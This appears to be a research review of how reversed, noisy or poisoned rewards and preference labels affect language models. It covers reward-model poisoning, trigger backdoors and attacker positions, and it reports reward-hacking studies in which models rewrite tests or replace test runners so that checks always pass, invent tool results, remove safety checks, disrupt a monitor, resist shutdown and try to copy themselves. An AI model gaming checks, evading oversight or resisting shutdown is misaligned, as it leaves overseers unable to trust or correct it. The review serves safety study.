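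Before 92% of their harmful answers, the models with a trained character argued in their reasoning that their rules didn't apply, for instance because a homemade knife was "just a small weapon". The original model did this for only 34% of its harmful answers after the same training. A model with inverted values wouldn't need an excuse. Khursheed and colleagues had taught the models with a trained character to consider the constitution while reasoning, so some of this may be habit, and written reasoning doesn't always reveal what produced an answer. Still, the models' behavior looked more like bending the rules than adopting opposite ones.

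This training deliberately preserved refusals of undisguised harmful requests, so we can't tell from it how far the harm would have spread without that restriction. A flipped reward sign would have no such restriction, and it would also penalize honesty and helpfulness wherever the original reward favored them.

### When correct labels produce the opposite answer

All these experiments began with a reward that favored bad answers, but direct preference optimization (DPO) can push a model in the wrong direction even when every label is correct.

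DPO can make both answers in a pair less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls further, and the lost probability goes to other answers. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement and shows that the answers that gain probability can mean the opposite of the preferred one.

In the first and simplest experiment, a model read a statement and replied with one token to show whether it agreed. It was trained on a single statement, with one preferred reply and one rejected reply. When the small model OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, averaged over ten runs with different statements, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "No" and "Never" became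 more likely.

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called a vector. If $W_z$ is the vector for token $z$, and $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the preferred and rejected replies, then for any other token Razin and colleagues found that

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\pi(z\mid x)\ \propto\ \big\langle W_z,\ W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}\big\rangle$$

apart from a term that is the same for all such tokens. The angle brackets stand for the dot product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. Training therefore favors tokens that resemble the difference between the two replies, which may not resemble the preferred reply itself.

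Suppose each word's vector has two numbers, one for agreement and one for informality. Let "No" be $(-2,1)$ and "Never" be $(-3,0)$. Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives $(1,1)$, which points toward agreement because "No" is the milder refusal. The dot product of this difference with "Yes" at $(2,1)$ is 3, while its dot product with another negative word at $(-2,0)$ is −2. The label was meant to teach the model which negative word to use, but the model has learned to be less negative.

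The same thing happened in realistic safety training. Razin and colleagues had two chat models write pairs of answers to unsafe requests, labeled refusals as better than other answers, and trained each model on its own pairs. Refusals fell from 80.5% to 54.8% in Gemma-2B and from 74.4% to 33.4% in Llama-3-8B. The drop was similar on requests the models hadn't seen in training. Both models already refused most unsafe requests, so in more than 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. Like "No" and "Never", these answers were too similar for training on the comparison to have the intended effect.

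The team therefore looked for a way to measure similarity as the model represents it. If $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the preferred and rejected answers, their score is

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle s^+,s^-\rangle-\lVert s^+\rVert^2$$

Higher scores mean more similar answers. In the researchers' tests, this score identified the pairs that caused the most displacement, while the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rate as intended. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but refusals fell again when more pairs were kept. Adding a term that rewards imitation of the preferred answer also prevented the fall, though it raised refusals less.

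Razin and colleagues measured only how often the models refused, so their result is a partial loss of restraint rather than an inversion. It matters for a reversal because it shows that training does not always move a model toward what its labels favor. Someone investigating such a failure could find every label and sign correct.

### Mathematics scores that survive wrong rewards

Some models have improved at mathematics even when trained with random or plainly wrong rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, traces the debate over these findings to a result from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics. The model gained 21.4 percentage points on the MATH-500 test after training on random rewards, compared with 29.1 points after training on correct ones. If language models generally behaved this way, a reversed reward might do much less damage than the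 formulas suggest.

*Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared two general-purpose models on several kinds of problem. The table gives some of the results as percentages of correct answers. "Operation" is a set of reasoning problems from the KOR-Bench collection, and SynLogic consists of computer-generated logic puzzles.

| Model and test | Before | Incorrect rewards | Random rewards | Correct rewards |
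|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 57.0 | 57.5 | 71.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 26.4 | 26.8 | 38.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 27.2 | 60.8 | 53.6 | 82.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 42.6 |

Correct rewards worked best every time. Wrong rewards helped mainly when the model could already solve many of the problems given several attempts. Wu, Wang and colleagues conclude that a model with strong skills needs only a little training to bring them out, even with poor rewards, whereas learning something unfamiliar requires accurate rewards.

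Another explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed the missing text word for word in 54.6% of cases and correctly answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems, compared with 3.8% and 2.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a newer test, Qwen completed none of the problems word for word. Wu, Zhang and colleagues argue that wrong rewards prompt the model to retrieve answers it has memorized. They also found that Qwen already scored much higher without the standard chat format before training with these rewards, so much of its apparent improvement came from getting used to that format.

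*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memory explanation by examining the network's internal workings, and identifies layers that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recall. But it treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That comes close to assuming the conclusion, since the model might also have improved because it learned something.

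A random reward contains no information about which answer is better, so some researchers look to the training method to explain why models trained on one can still improve. Methods such as GRPO use clipping, which limits how much one update can change a token's probability. The limit is proportional to the token's current probability, so with a 20% limit, a token at 80% can rise to 96%, but one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Clipping may therefore strengthen a model's existing habits, and Qwen's habit of reasoning in the style of computer code seems to help it with mathematics. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's answers are. *Checking the Checkers* reports an objection that the bias from clipping is too small to explain the gains, and that some models outside the Qwen family improve too.

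Wu, Wang and colleagues found no sign that Qwen had seen the Operation problems, yet incorrect rewards more than doubled its score on them, so memory can't be the whole explanation. *Checking the Checkers* describes the question as open, partly because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping. Either way, these results concern skills that wrong rewards brought out. They give no reason to think that a model's refusals or honesty would also survive, and the refusals in the compliance experiments did not.

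Many of the "wrong" rewards weren't reversed. In one version that Wu, Zhang and colleagues used, the model earned 1 only for matching a particular wrong answer that it had often given. Most wrong answers therefore earned 0, as did the right one. A sign flip is harsher because every wrong answer earns more than the right one. They also tested a sign flip, on newly generated arithmetic problems that Qwen couldn't have memorized. Correct rewards steadily improved its performance, random ones made training unstable, and exactly reversed ones quickly eroded its ability.

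This erosion could mean that the model forgot how to calculate, or that it still knew how but had learned to avoid the right answer. Multiple-choice versions of the arithmetic problems could distinguish the two more easily than open-ended versions, where a wild guess is almost never right and both kinds of model would score close to zero.

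## How much corrupted feedback it takes to turn a reward model around

OpenAI's 2019 bug reversed the reward for every answer the model wrote. Someone who tampers with preference data can usually reach only part of it, and honest raters also make mistakes. Whether the resulting reward model favors harmful answers depends on how many labels are wrong and which ones. Random errors must affect more than half of the labels to have this effect. Far fewer errors can reverse the model's preferences on one subject if they are concentrated there. Two researchers reversed the preferences of leading reward models across many kinds of advice with 1,000 reversed pairs.

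### Random mistakes

Suppose raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability $p$, and something then flips a fraction $e$ of the labels at random. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, give the probability that a label still favors A:

$$\tilde p=(1-e)\,p+e\,(1-p)=p-e(2p-1)$$

The first term covers labels that favored A and stayed as they were, and the second covers labels that favored B and got flipped. Subtracting one half from both sides shows what the flips do to any preference:

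$$\tilde p-\tfrac12=(1-2e)\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

Random flips pull every preference toward an even split by the same factor, and they reverse the order only when $e$ is above one half. The table below shows the results when 90% of raters prefer A. The last column is the difference in scores that a Bradley–Terry model would fit to the labels, $\log\big(\tilde p/(1-\tilde p)\big)$.

| Labels flipped | Labels favoring A | Score of A minus score of B |
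|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 42% | −0.32 |
| 100% | 10% | −2.20 |

With plenty of data, flipping a fifth of the labels more than halves the gap between A's and B's scores, but A still scores higher. With 40% of labels flipped, 58% should still favor A, but the majority would favor B in about one in twenty samples of 100 labels and almost never in samples of 1,000.

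Experiments with real preference data roughly fit the formula. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on a public set of comparisons from Anthropic after randomly swapping between 0% and 50% of the labels. Swapping about 16% of the labels halved the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers in a small model, while a model with two billion parameters took about 33%. For a 90% preference, the formula gives 19%. The small model still picked the preferred answer more than 61% of the time with 30% of the labels swapped, and fell to chance only at 50%. Even then, it tended to score longer answers higher. A reward model that learns nothing from its labels may still score some kinds of answers higher than others, and training a policy on it will produce more of those answers.

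Policies trained on noisy labels are similarly tolerant. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024), training still improved models when 45% of the labels were wrong, with win rates above one half. Adding ten percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, but could lower it by 20 to 30 points when noise was above 40%. With completely random labels, the win rate fell below one half, so training made the models worse.

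### The same threshold for automatic graders

Programs that check answers to mathematics and coding problems make mistakes of two kinds. They reject some correct answers and accept some wrong ones. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this does to GRPO, the method that compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. What matters is the difference between the share of correct answers that pass and the share of wrong answers that pass:

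$$J=P(\text{pass}\mid\text{correct})-P(\text{pass}\mid\text{wrong})$$

If $b$ is the probability that the policy gives a wrong answer, then in their simplified model it changes during training at the rate

$$\frac{db}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,b^2(1-b)^2$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed of learning and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, apart from the minus sign in front, so the sign of $J$ alone decides the direction. A grader that passes 90% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones has a $J$ of 0.3, and the policy still improves, although the grader accepts most of its mistakes. If the grader passed only 50% of the correct answers, $J$ would be −0.1 and wrong answers would gradually take over. At zero, the policy drifts without improving.

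If a grader gives the wrong verdict with probability $e$ on every answer, $J$ equals $1-2e$, the same factor that shrinks preferences in the label formula, so both thresholds are at $e = 1/2$. Rad and colleagues tested this threshold by adding artificial errors to the grading of Python problems while they trained a model with three billion parameters. The model's accuracy on new problems rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative. In their theory, a noisy grader with a positive $J$ slows learning but doesn't change where it ends.

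Real test suites seem accurate enough to avoid reversing what a model learns. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports training three families of models with tests weak enough to accept some faulty programs. The share of wrong answers fell in one family and stayed about the same in the other two, even after twice as much training. The average hid differences between tasks, though. In one run, close to half of the reward given by mistake went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on particular tasks.

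Even a grader with a negative $J$ would mostly train a model to write bad programs, which would make it less capable without necessarily giving it any tendency to harm people. But if a reward model scores advice, the answers it wrongly rewards may be dangerous.

### Errors that fall in one place

Wrong labels are rarely spread evenly. Xu and colleagues criticize earlier work for assuming one flip rate for the whole dataset, when the chance of a mistake depends on what the rater is reading. Long or difficult answers, for instance, probably cause more errors. The researchers use their formula with a separate $e$ for each comparison to build a training loss that corrects for flips.

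Using a separate $e$ for each subject also shows why a few wrong labels can be enough to reverse a reward model's preference. Take 10,000 comparisons, of which 200 concern doses of medicine, and suppose that 90% of honest raters prefer the safe answer. Flipping 150 of those 200 labels leaves 98.5% of the dataset untouched. Among the dose comparisons, though, $e$ is 0.75, and the share of labels favoring the safe answer falls to $0.9-0.75\times0.8=0.3$. A reward model that learned the subject separately would prefer the dangerous dose. Random flips at the same overall rate of 1.5% would have lowered the share only from 90% to 88.8%.

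A bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used set of AI-written ratings, put some of the worst answers on top, which random noise would seldom do. Argilla, a company that makes software for labeling data, found the problem while browsing the highest-rated answers. Many were poor and had highly negative written critiques, yet they had the top score of 10. When Argilla described the bug, it had narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples. Wu gives a larger figure, reporting that corrected ratings changed which answer was preferred in nearly half of all the examples.

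Wu also tested whether it matters which labels are wrong. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the clearest difference in quality left most of what the reward model had learned intact. Swapping the labels on the 30% that were the closest calls erased nearly all of it, and the small model reversed its preference on 40% of pairs, compared with 44% when Wu swapped half of all the labels at random. Wu attributes this to close calls contributing more than their share to what the model learns. The simple formula wouldn't have predicted the difference, because it treats each kind of comparison separately, while a neural network applies what it learns from one kind to others. Tired or careless raters are also most likely to err on close calls, so ordinary mistakes may do more damage than tests with random errors suggest.

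### A thousand reversed pairs

The clearest case of a reward model turned around comes from Puri and Prakash. They started with two of the best open reward models, an eight-billion-parameter model built on Llama and another of the same size built on Qwen. The developers had trained these models on 26 million preference pairs. Puri and Prakash fine-tuned them on another 1,000 pairs from a single subject, either medicine or personal finance. Each pair contained sound advice and plausible but harmful advice, about equally long and equally hedged, and the harmful advice was always labeled as the better answer.

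They then tested the models on 799 new pairs covering eight subjects. A different AI model wrote these so that the reward models couldn't just recognize the style of the training examples. Before the extra training, neither reward model scored the harmful answer higher in any pair. Afterwards, the Llama model trained on medical pairs preferred harmful advice in 86% of cases across the seven other subjects, and the one trained on financial pairs did so in 97%. Medical training reversed the model's preference in every pair about home safety but in only 55% of those about relationships.

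Narrow training alone doesn't explain the reversal. The comparison model trained on politeness scored harmful advice higher in only 9.5% of pairs, or 19% when the researchers adjusted all of its parameters instead of a small added set. Adjusting all the parameters using medical pairs with reversed labels produced a rate of 93%. Even the 9.5% may be due to hedging, because both the polite answers in training and the harmful answers in the test contained more hedges than the answers they were paired with.

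The reversed models also kept their general ability to judge answers. On RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, the Llama model's overall score fell from 83.8 to 79.0 after financial training and to 78.5 after medical training. Both versions still scored higher than the unmodified Qwen model, at 77.9.

Puri and Prakash used the same 1,000 pairs to train the language models that the reward models were built from. They trained some to imitate the harmful answers and others on the full pairs with DPO. Because a language model doesn't output a score, they compared the likelihoods it assigned to the two answers in each test pair, averaged over each answer's length. The table gives the percentage of test pairs, across all eight subjects, in which each model assigned the harmful answer the higher likelihood.

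| Model family and training subject | Language model before | After imitation | After DPO | Reward model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama, medicine | 24.8 | 54.2 | 66.8 | 87.6 |
| Llama, finance | 24.8 | 56.1 | 71.2 | 97.6 |
| Qwen, medicine | 22.5 | 46.3 | 30.0 | 91.5 |
| Qwen, finance | 22.5 | 47.4 | 30.9 | 95.7 |

The reward models changed far more, even though they had started at zero. The comparison isn't quite even, because a reward model's whole job is to score answers, while a language model never has to rank two finished texts by likelihood. The language models' written answers are more informative. On the open-ended questions used to detect emergent misalignment, the imitation-trained models gave misaligned answers between 1.2% and 8% of the time. The DPO-trained models gave none in 800 answers. They included the Llama models that now assigned the harmful answer a higher likelihood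 in about 70% of pairs, so a model can evidently rank harmful advice above sound advice without writing it.

### Compression and rotation

A reward model represents a prompt and an answer as a vector $h$ at the last token, and the score is the dot product of $h$ with a second vector, $w$. If $\alpha$ is the angle between them, the reward is

$$r=w\cdot h=\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert\cos\alpha$$

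The reward is positive when the angle is below 90° and negative when it is above 90°. In the Llama model, $w$ has a length of about 0.99 and the average $h$ has a length of about 145. Fine-tuning hardly changed either length, and it rotated $w$ by less than half a degree. The reversal must therefore come from a change in the direction of $h$, as the average angles show. The rewards in the table follow from the formula.

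| Llama reward model | Angle, sound advice | Angle, harmful advice | Reward, sound | Reward, harmful |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before fine-tuning | 77.9° | 92.8° | 30.1 | −7.0 |
| Trained on politeness | 89.9° | 91.1° | 0.1 | −2.9 |
| Trained on harmful medical advice | 90.0° | 89.0° | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| Trained on harmful financial advice | 90.3° | 88.9° | −0.8 | 2.8 |

The model came to represent sound and harmful advice in almost the same way. The angle between the two answers in a pair shrank from 27.6° to about 4°, and the difference in their angles to $w$ shrank from 15° to little more than 1°. Training on politeness had the same effect, so this compression doesn't require harmful data. Only the reversed pairs also caused a small rotation, which moved harmful advice to the favored side.

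Compression came first. After 10 of the 63 training steps, it had closed 70% of the difference in the Llama model, which still scored harmful advice higher in at most 8% of pairs. By then, a turn of a few degrees was enough to change which answer scored higher. This suggests that a reward model with a huge margin in favor of sound advice is less secure than it looks, because further training on almost any narrow data may remove most of that margin. But Puri and Prakash haven't shown that a reversal requires compression. Under DPO, the Llama language model came to favor harmful answers while its representations of the two kinds of answer moved further apart.

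The reversed preference was much weaker than the original one. Sound advice had led by 37 points, and harmful advice now led by about 3. The effect of this on a policy depends on the training method. With a fixed KL penalty, a 3-point gap pushes the policy less than a 37-point gap. But GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of answers, so shrinking all the rewards by the same factor changes almost nothing. A 3-point lead for harmful advice could therefore steer the policy about as strongly as the original lead for sound advice.

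### Where the reversal stops

The reversed reward models had learned to prefer bad advice, which is narrower than preferring harm in general. Puri and Prakash also built 800 pairs of answers to the eight open-ended questions from the research on emergent misalignment. The Llama model scored the harmful answer higher in only 17% of pairs after medical training and 37% after financial training, and the Qwen model did so in 24% and 51%. Before training, both models did so in about 1% of pairs or less.

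Results differed widely between questions, which the averages don't show. When a user who was fed up with their husband asked for advice, the Llama model preferred the harmful answer 69% or 90% of the time, depending on its training. The rates were 1% and 18% for a question about what the AI would do as ruler of the world, and 0% and 3% for one about historical figures. This fits the earlier finding that harm spreads most readily to questions resembling the training data. The Llama model also still recognized most unsafe answers in the safety part of RewardBench 2, where its accuracy fell by 7 to 11 points, to between 85% and 90%.

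The figure of 1,000 pairs is also less alarming than it first appears, because they were the only pairs in the final round of training and every label in them was reversed ($e = 1$ in the label formula). The reward models had already learned from 26 million pairs, about 26,000 for each reversed one. If someone had scattered the reversed pairs through that earlier data, the correct labels would probably have outweighed them. When OpenAI's researchers trained a language model on a mix of good and bad health advice, they saw mild misalignment only once a quarter of the advice was bad. The 1,000-pair study is therefore good evidence about what someone can do with a finished reward model, but much weaker evidence about what a dishonest rater can do to a large dataset.

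Most of the results also come from single training runs, on two reward models from the same developer. AI wrote both the training pairs and the test pairs to similar specifications.

### Whether a policy follows its reward model

Puri and Prakash didn't train any policy on their reversed reward models, and they say they inferred the danger to other people's models. Earlier work gives some idea of what might happen if someone did train a policy on one.

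Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied a rater who wants a model to comply with harmful requests whenever a secret trigger appears, and to behave normally otherwise. Before poisoning, the reward model picked the safer of two answers 75% of the time. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons was enough to make it usually prefer the less safe answer when the trigger was present. It then picked the safer one 44% of the time, and about 30% of the time with 4% poisoned. Without the trigger, its accuracy hardly changed, even when 10% of the data was poisoned.

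The policy was harder to corrupt. For the backdoor to survive reinforcement learning in models with up to 13 billion parameters, the attacker had to mislabel around 5% of the data, ten times what it took to reverse the reward model. Less was enough when the attacker targeted a single harmful topic. Rando and Tramèr point out that the attacker can mislabel answers only while the reward model is being trained. In the next stage the policy generates its own answers, which the attacker can't choose, so it has to produce harmful text before the reward model can reinforce it. After a successful attack, the model was unrestrained whenever the trigger was present.

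*LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) traces how corrupted labels affect the reward model and then the policy, without a trigger. In its scenario, a customer uses training software to make a model less hateful, but the software secretly flips the labels on comparisons involving hate speech. Those comparisons made up a quarter of a dataset of about 6,200. Flipping all of them lowered one small reward model's accuracy from 65.7% to 59.1% and another's from 66.7% to 63.4%. Both also gave higher scores than before to a test set full of hateful text.

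They then trained three versions of GPT-2 on the corrupted reward models. A clean reward model generally gave the policies' answers lower scores, and flipping a quarter of the hate-speech labels, about 6% of the dataset, was enough to make a marked difference. The pattern wasn't consistent, however. The largest version's answers scored near zero, which Entezami and Naseh interpret as lower quality. They used models with fewer than a billion parameters and no human judges, so it is hard to say how much of the drop in scores came from hateful answers and how much from answers that were just lower in quality.

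Given these studies, a policy trained on a reversed reward model would probably pick up some of its preferences. The studies don't show whether the policy would become a capable assistant that gives bad advice in answer to ordinary questions, which is what Puri and Prakash's reward models would reward. Someone would have to train a modern policy on one of those reward models to find out.

### Who could tamper with the feedback

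How much an attacker can achieve depends heavily on where in the reward channel the attacker works.

| Who | What they could change | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Paid raters | Labels on the comparisons they receive | Each sees a small part of the data |
| Users who give feedback | Votes on answers the model wrote for them | They can't write the answers, and other people vote too |
| Operators of training platforms | Any label or score that passes through their software | Customers can inspect the data and test the result |
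| Publishers of open reward models | The entire reward model | Developers can test it before they use it |
| Insiders at an AI company | Labels, reward model or code, including the sign of the reward | Colleagues' reviews and restrictions on access |

*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) derives upper and lower bounds on how many labels an attacker needs to flip if, like a rater, they can change labels but not the answers themselves. When a dataset contains many more comparisons than the reward model has features for describing answers, different sets of flips can produce nearly the same reward model, so the attacker can choose a small set. In tests where the aim was only to make a model write longer answers, this took 8% to 30% fewer flips than an existing attack that flipped 5% of the labels. On the largest dataset, with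 160,800 comparisons, the attacker would still have to flip roughly 5,600 to 6,400 labels.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proved for a simplified form of DPO that each flipped label can shift the training signal only by a limited amount. The minimum number of flips therefore grows with the distance between what the model would learn from clean data and what the attacker wants it to learn. A preference for longer answers is probably close to what a model would learn anyway, while a complete reversal of its values is about as far away as a target can be. Attacks that change length or style with few flipped labels are therefore weak evidence of how many a reversal would take.

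Users have less control than raters, but there are far more of them, and anyone can become one. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a person with only a chat window and buttons to approve or disapprove of answers could change what a model told everyone else. The model could be made to treat invented facts as true, report false financial news and tend to write insecure code. Hundreds of interactions were enough, and the model's score on a test of general knowledge barely changed. The insecure code is worrying because training on it can cause emergent misalignment, although the attack aimed only to produce the code.

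In the main experiments with invented facts, the attacker supplied 10% of a dataset of 2,000 examples, a share that a single user of a popular chatbot would struggle to reach. Hillel and colleagues reply that a large dataset may offer less protection than it seems to, citing research in which the success of poisoning depended on the number of bad examples, not their share of the data. Yang and colleagues cite a theoretical result that appears to conflict with this, in which the number of false comparisons an attacker must add is proportional to the size of the dataset. Both could be right about different targets. A few hundred votes may be enough to teach a claim about an imaginary animal, because hardly any honest data contradicts it, but an attacker promoting harmful advice would have to outweigh the honest data that regularly contradicts that preference.

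Platforms and insiders don't face this problem, because they can alter labels after honest people have supplied them. The raters might not notice the change. Wu had 50 people compare AI answers and, on some trials, showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and many justified a choice they hadn't made. The swaps were easier to miss because people couldn't see the two answers side by side at that point.

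Publishers of reward models are the best-placed outsiders. They can run the last round of training themselves, as Puri and Prakash did, and offer the result for download, so they don't need to outweigh anyone's honest labels. An insider with access to the training code could do more with less effort, because changing one sign reverses the reward on every subject, including those that 1,000 pairs of bad advice barely affected.

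## Whether flawed rewards corrupt values without an attacker

A reward can be wrong even if nobody tampers with it and the code has no sign errors, because developers can rarely measure exactly what they want. A model that solves programming problems is usually rewarded when its code passes a set of tests, so it can also earn the reward by rewriting the tests. The model might learn only to cheat at programming, which would make its code unreliable. Learning to cheat might also affect its behavior elsewhere, since models fine-tuned on insecure code gave harmful advice about unrelated subjects. Several teams have tested whether this happens, and their results conflict.

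### Faulty rewards in released models

The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI had to withdraw, is probably the best-known case of a faulty reward reaching the public. *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues) cites it as a notable example of reward hacking. A model that flatters users is still far from having inverted values, although its flattery can seriously harm someone who believes they are a prophet.

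A pre-release version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, confidently answered questions that it could have answered only with tools it didn't have. Wang and colleagues report that the researchers who discovered this suspected it was partly caused by reward hacking. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites the safety reports for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 as evidence that recent leading models still hack their rewards.

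Released models don't clearly show what a faulty reward does by itself, though, because companies also give them safety training. Schoen, a researcher at the testing group Apollo Research, thinks this is why released Claude models often behave well when they recognize that a situation is a trap. On this view, an earlier version of Claude that had learned to cheat but had no further safety training would behave much worse. To isolate the effect of a faulty reward, researchers have to train models on one themselves.

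### Graders that reward wrong answers

Wang and colleagues did this with o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model. They used four of the subjects from their work on bad examples: code, health, law and car maintenance. One automatic grader rewarded inaccurate answers and another rewarded accurate ones. They then asked the models 44 questions from the research on emergent misalignment. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed intent to harm or control people, or encouraged something illegal or unethical.

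The models rewarded for wrong answers became more misaligned as training went on, and the effect was substantial in many of the subjects. They also became less coherent, so the researchers used the latest version of each model that gave incoherent answers less than 5% of the time.

This result matters because a reward contains so little information. It is a single number, whereas a written example of bad advice gives the model hundreds of words to imitate, including the tone of someone who doesn't care what happens to the reader. Wang and colleagues conclude that broad misalignment must be "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has some representation of it from earlier training.

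It is also the best evidence so far about reversed rewards for ordinary requests. The experiments that rewarded compliance with harmful requests produced unrestrained models, but they left ordinary requests out of training. In this experiment, the model earned its reward by misleading people who had asked for sound advice, and the harmful behavior spread. But the grader preferred every wrong answer to every right one, which is closer to flipping the reward's sign than to the loopholes developers usually leave by mistake.

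A harmless reward can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans rewarded a model for its winnings in repeated rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which a player wins more in any single round by betraying the other. The model learned to betray its cooperative opponent, and afterwards it was consistently more selfish in other tests, including one about dividing money with a stranger. The reward measured winnings accurately, yet training on it made the model greedier. That is a change in its values, but greed in a game is much milder than a wish to harm users.

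### A thousand harmless cheats

Taylor and colleagues collected 1,073 short dialogues in which a user sets a task and explains how they will grade the answer, and the assistant exploits the grading method. For example, a user might plan to check an email for polite phrases, and the assistant would fill a poor email with them. The dialogues covered 35 kinds of low-stakes task, and the team removed any that contained lies or dangerous advice. They then fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4.1, to imitate the assistant.

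The fine-tuning also led GPT-4.1 to attempt other kinds of cheating. When it played chess on a computer it could tamper with, it tried to cheat 94% of the time. When the researchers told it to cheat, it succeeded only 8% of the time, compared with 27% before fine-tuning, probably because the short training dialogues had made it worse at long tasks.

GPT-4.1 also showed the broader misbehavior seen in models trained on insecure code. It wrote fantasies about dictatorship, advised users to poison their husbands, and tried to avoid being shut down. It usually did these things less often than models trained on insecure code or harmful medical advice, but it was more likely to try to copy itself to escape deletion. Mixing the cheating examples with many honest ones didn't prevent the effect.

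However, when Taylor and colleagues trained models on only the programming examples, no broad misalignment appeared. Their models learned from written examples, so these results show what happens when a model copies cheating. A model that discovers cheating through rewards might learn something else.

Another result raises doubts about whether cheating is the main cause. Woodruff (2025), in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned models to express unpopular tastes, with no mention of anything harmful, and this also made GPT-4.1 broadly misaligned. Further comparisons showed that the effect came from the unpopularity of the tastes. It may therefore take very little to misalign GPT-4.1. An email stuffed with polite phrases is odd as well as dishonest, and both qualities may have contributed to the effect.

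### Models that discover cheating through rewards

Wang and colleagues tested a model from the o3-mini family that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning on programming problems. Its grader didn't detect when the model altered the tests, and by the end of training it was cheating about 80% of the time. An otherwise similar model trained with a stricter grader almost never tried to cheat. Both models scored 0% on the 44 questions.

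The cheating model had still changed outside programming. It was more likely to invent answers to questions that required tools it didn't have, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of another goal. GPT-4o showed the same two changes after imitating 6,000 examples of cheating on tests, and it also scored 0% on the 44 questions. These models had learned to pretend a job was done and to remove obstacles, which is worrying, but they hadn't learned to wish people harm.

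In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK government's AI Security Institute trained four open models on programming problems with three built-in loopholes. In some runs, the instructions described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. In others, the instructions didn't mention the loopholes, but the model had first trained on about 70,000 invented articles and papers about them. Because of a misconfiguration, some runs used both methods.

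Most of the models learned to cheat, but the broader effects were uneven. The institute's researchers averaged each model's misalignment rate over six tests. The most misaligned model, a version of Olmo 3 with seven billion parameters, scored 14.8%. Most of this came from one test of whether the model would frame a colleague, which it failed 71% of the time. It averaged 3.6% on the other five. On the questions Betley and colleagues had used to discover emergent misalignment, the cheating Olmo models gave misaligned answers 1% to 4% of the time.

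These low rates partly reflect a strict judge. The original tests sometimes counted gibberish or confusion as misalignment, so Golechha and colleagues counted only clear signs of misalignment, such as evil intent, power-seeking or deliberate harm. They also trained comparison models the same way, but with the loopholes closed. The larger Olmo model was clearly more misaligned than its comparison model when it had trained on the invented documents. The difference was less certain for the smaller model because its comparison model had drifted toward misalignment without any cheating.

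The clearest negative result comes from two research fellows at MATS, an AI safety training program. In 2026 they trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 on a wide range of programming tasks with loopholes. The models had to find the loopholes themselves, and many required reasoning about the particular task. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. In one environment where it couldn't alter the tests, it replaced the program that ran them with one that always reported success.

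Both models then cheated more on unfamiliar tasks, but they gave misaligned answers to questions about character and personality only around 1% of the time. They scored about zero on the six kinds of test that the UK institute had adapted, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted a monitor, which it had also done before training.

The fellows even tried to provoke broader misalignment by reversing the logic of inoculation prompting. Partway through training, they added an instruction that cheating would be terrible and evil, so that a model that kept cheating would learn to defy a moral rule. The reward fell briefly and then recovered. The models never mentioned the instruction, and their scores on the misalignment tests hardly changed.

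| Experiment | Models | How they learned | Cheating afterwards | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, wrong answers | o3-mini | Rewards for inaccurate answers | Not measured | Substantial in many subjects |
| Wang and colleagues, altered tests | A model from the o3-mini family | Rewards, with a weak grader | About 80% | 0%, but more deception and sabotage of oversight |
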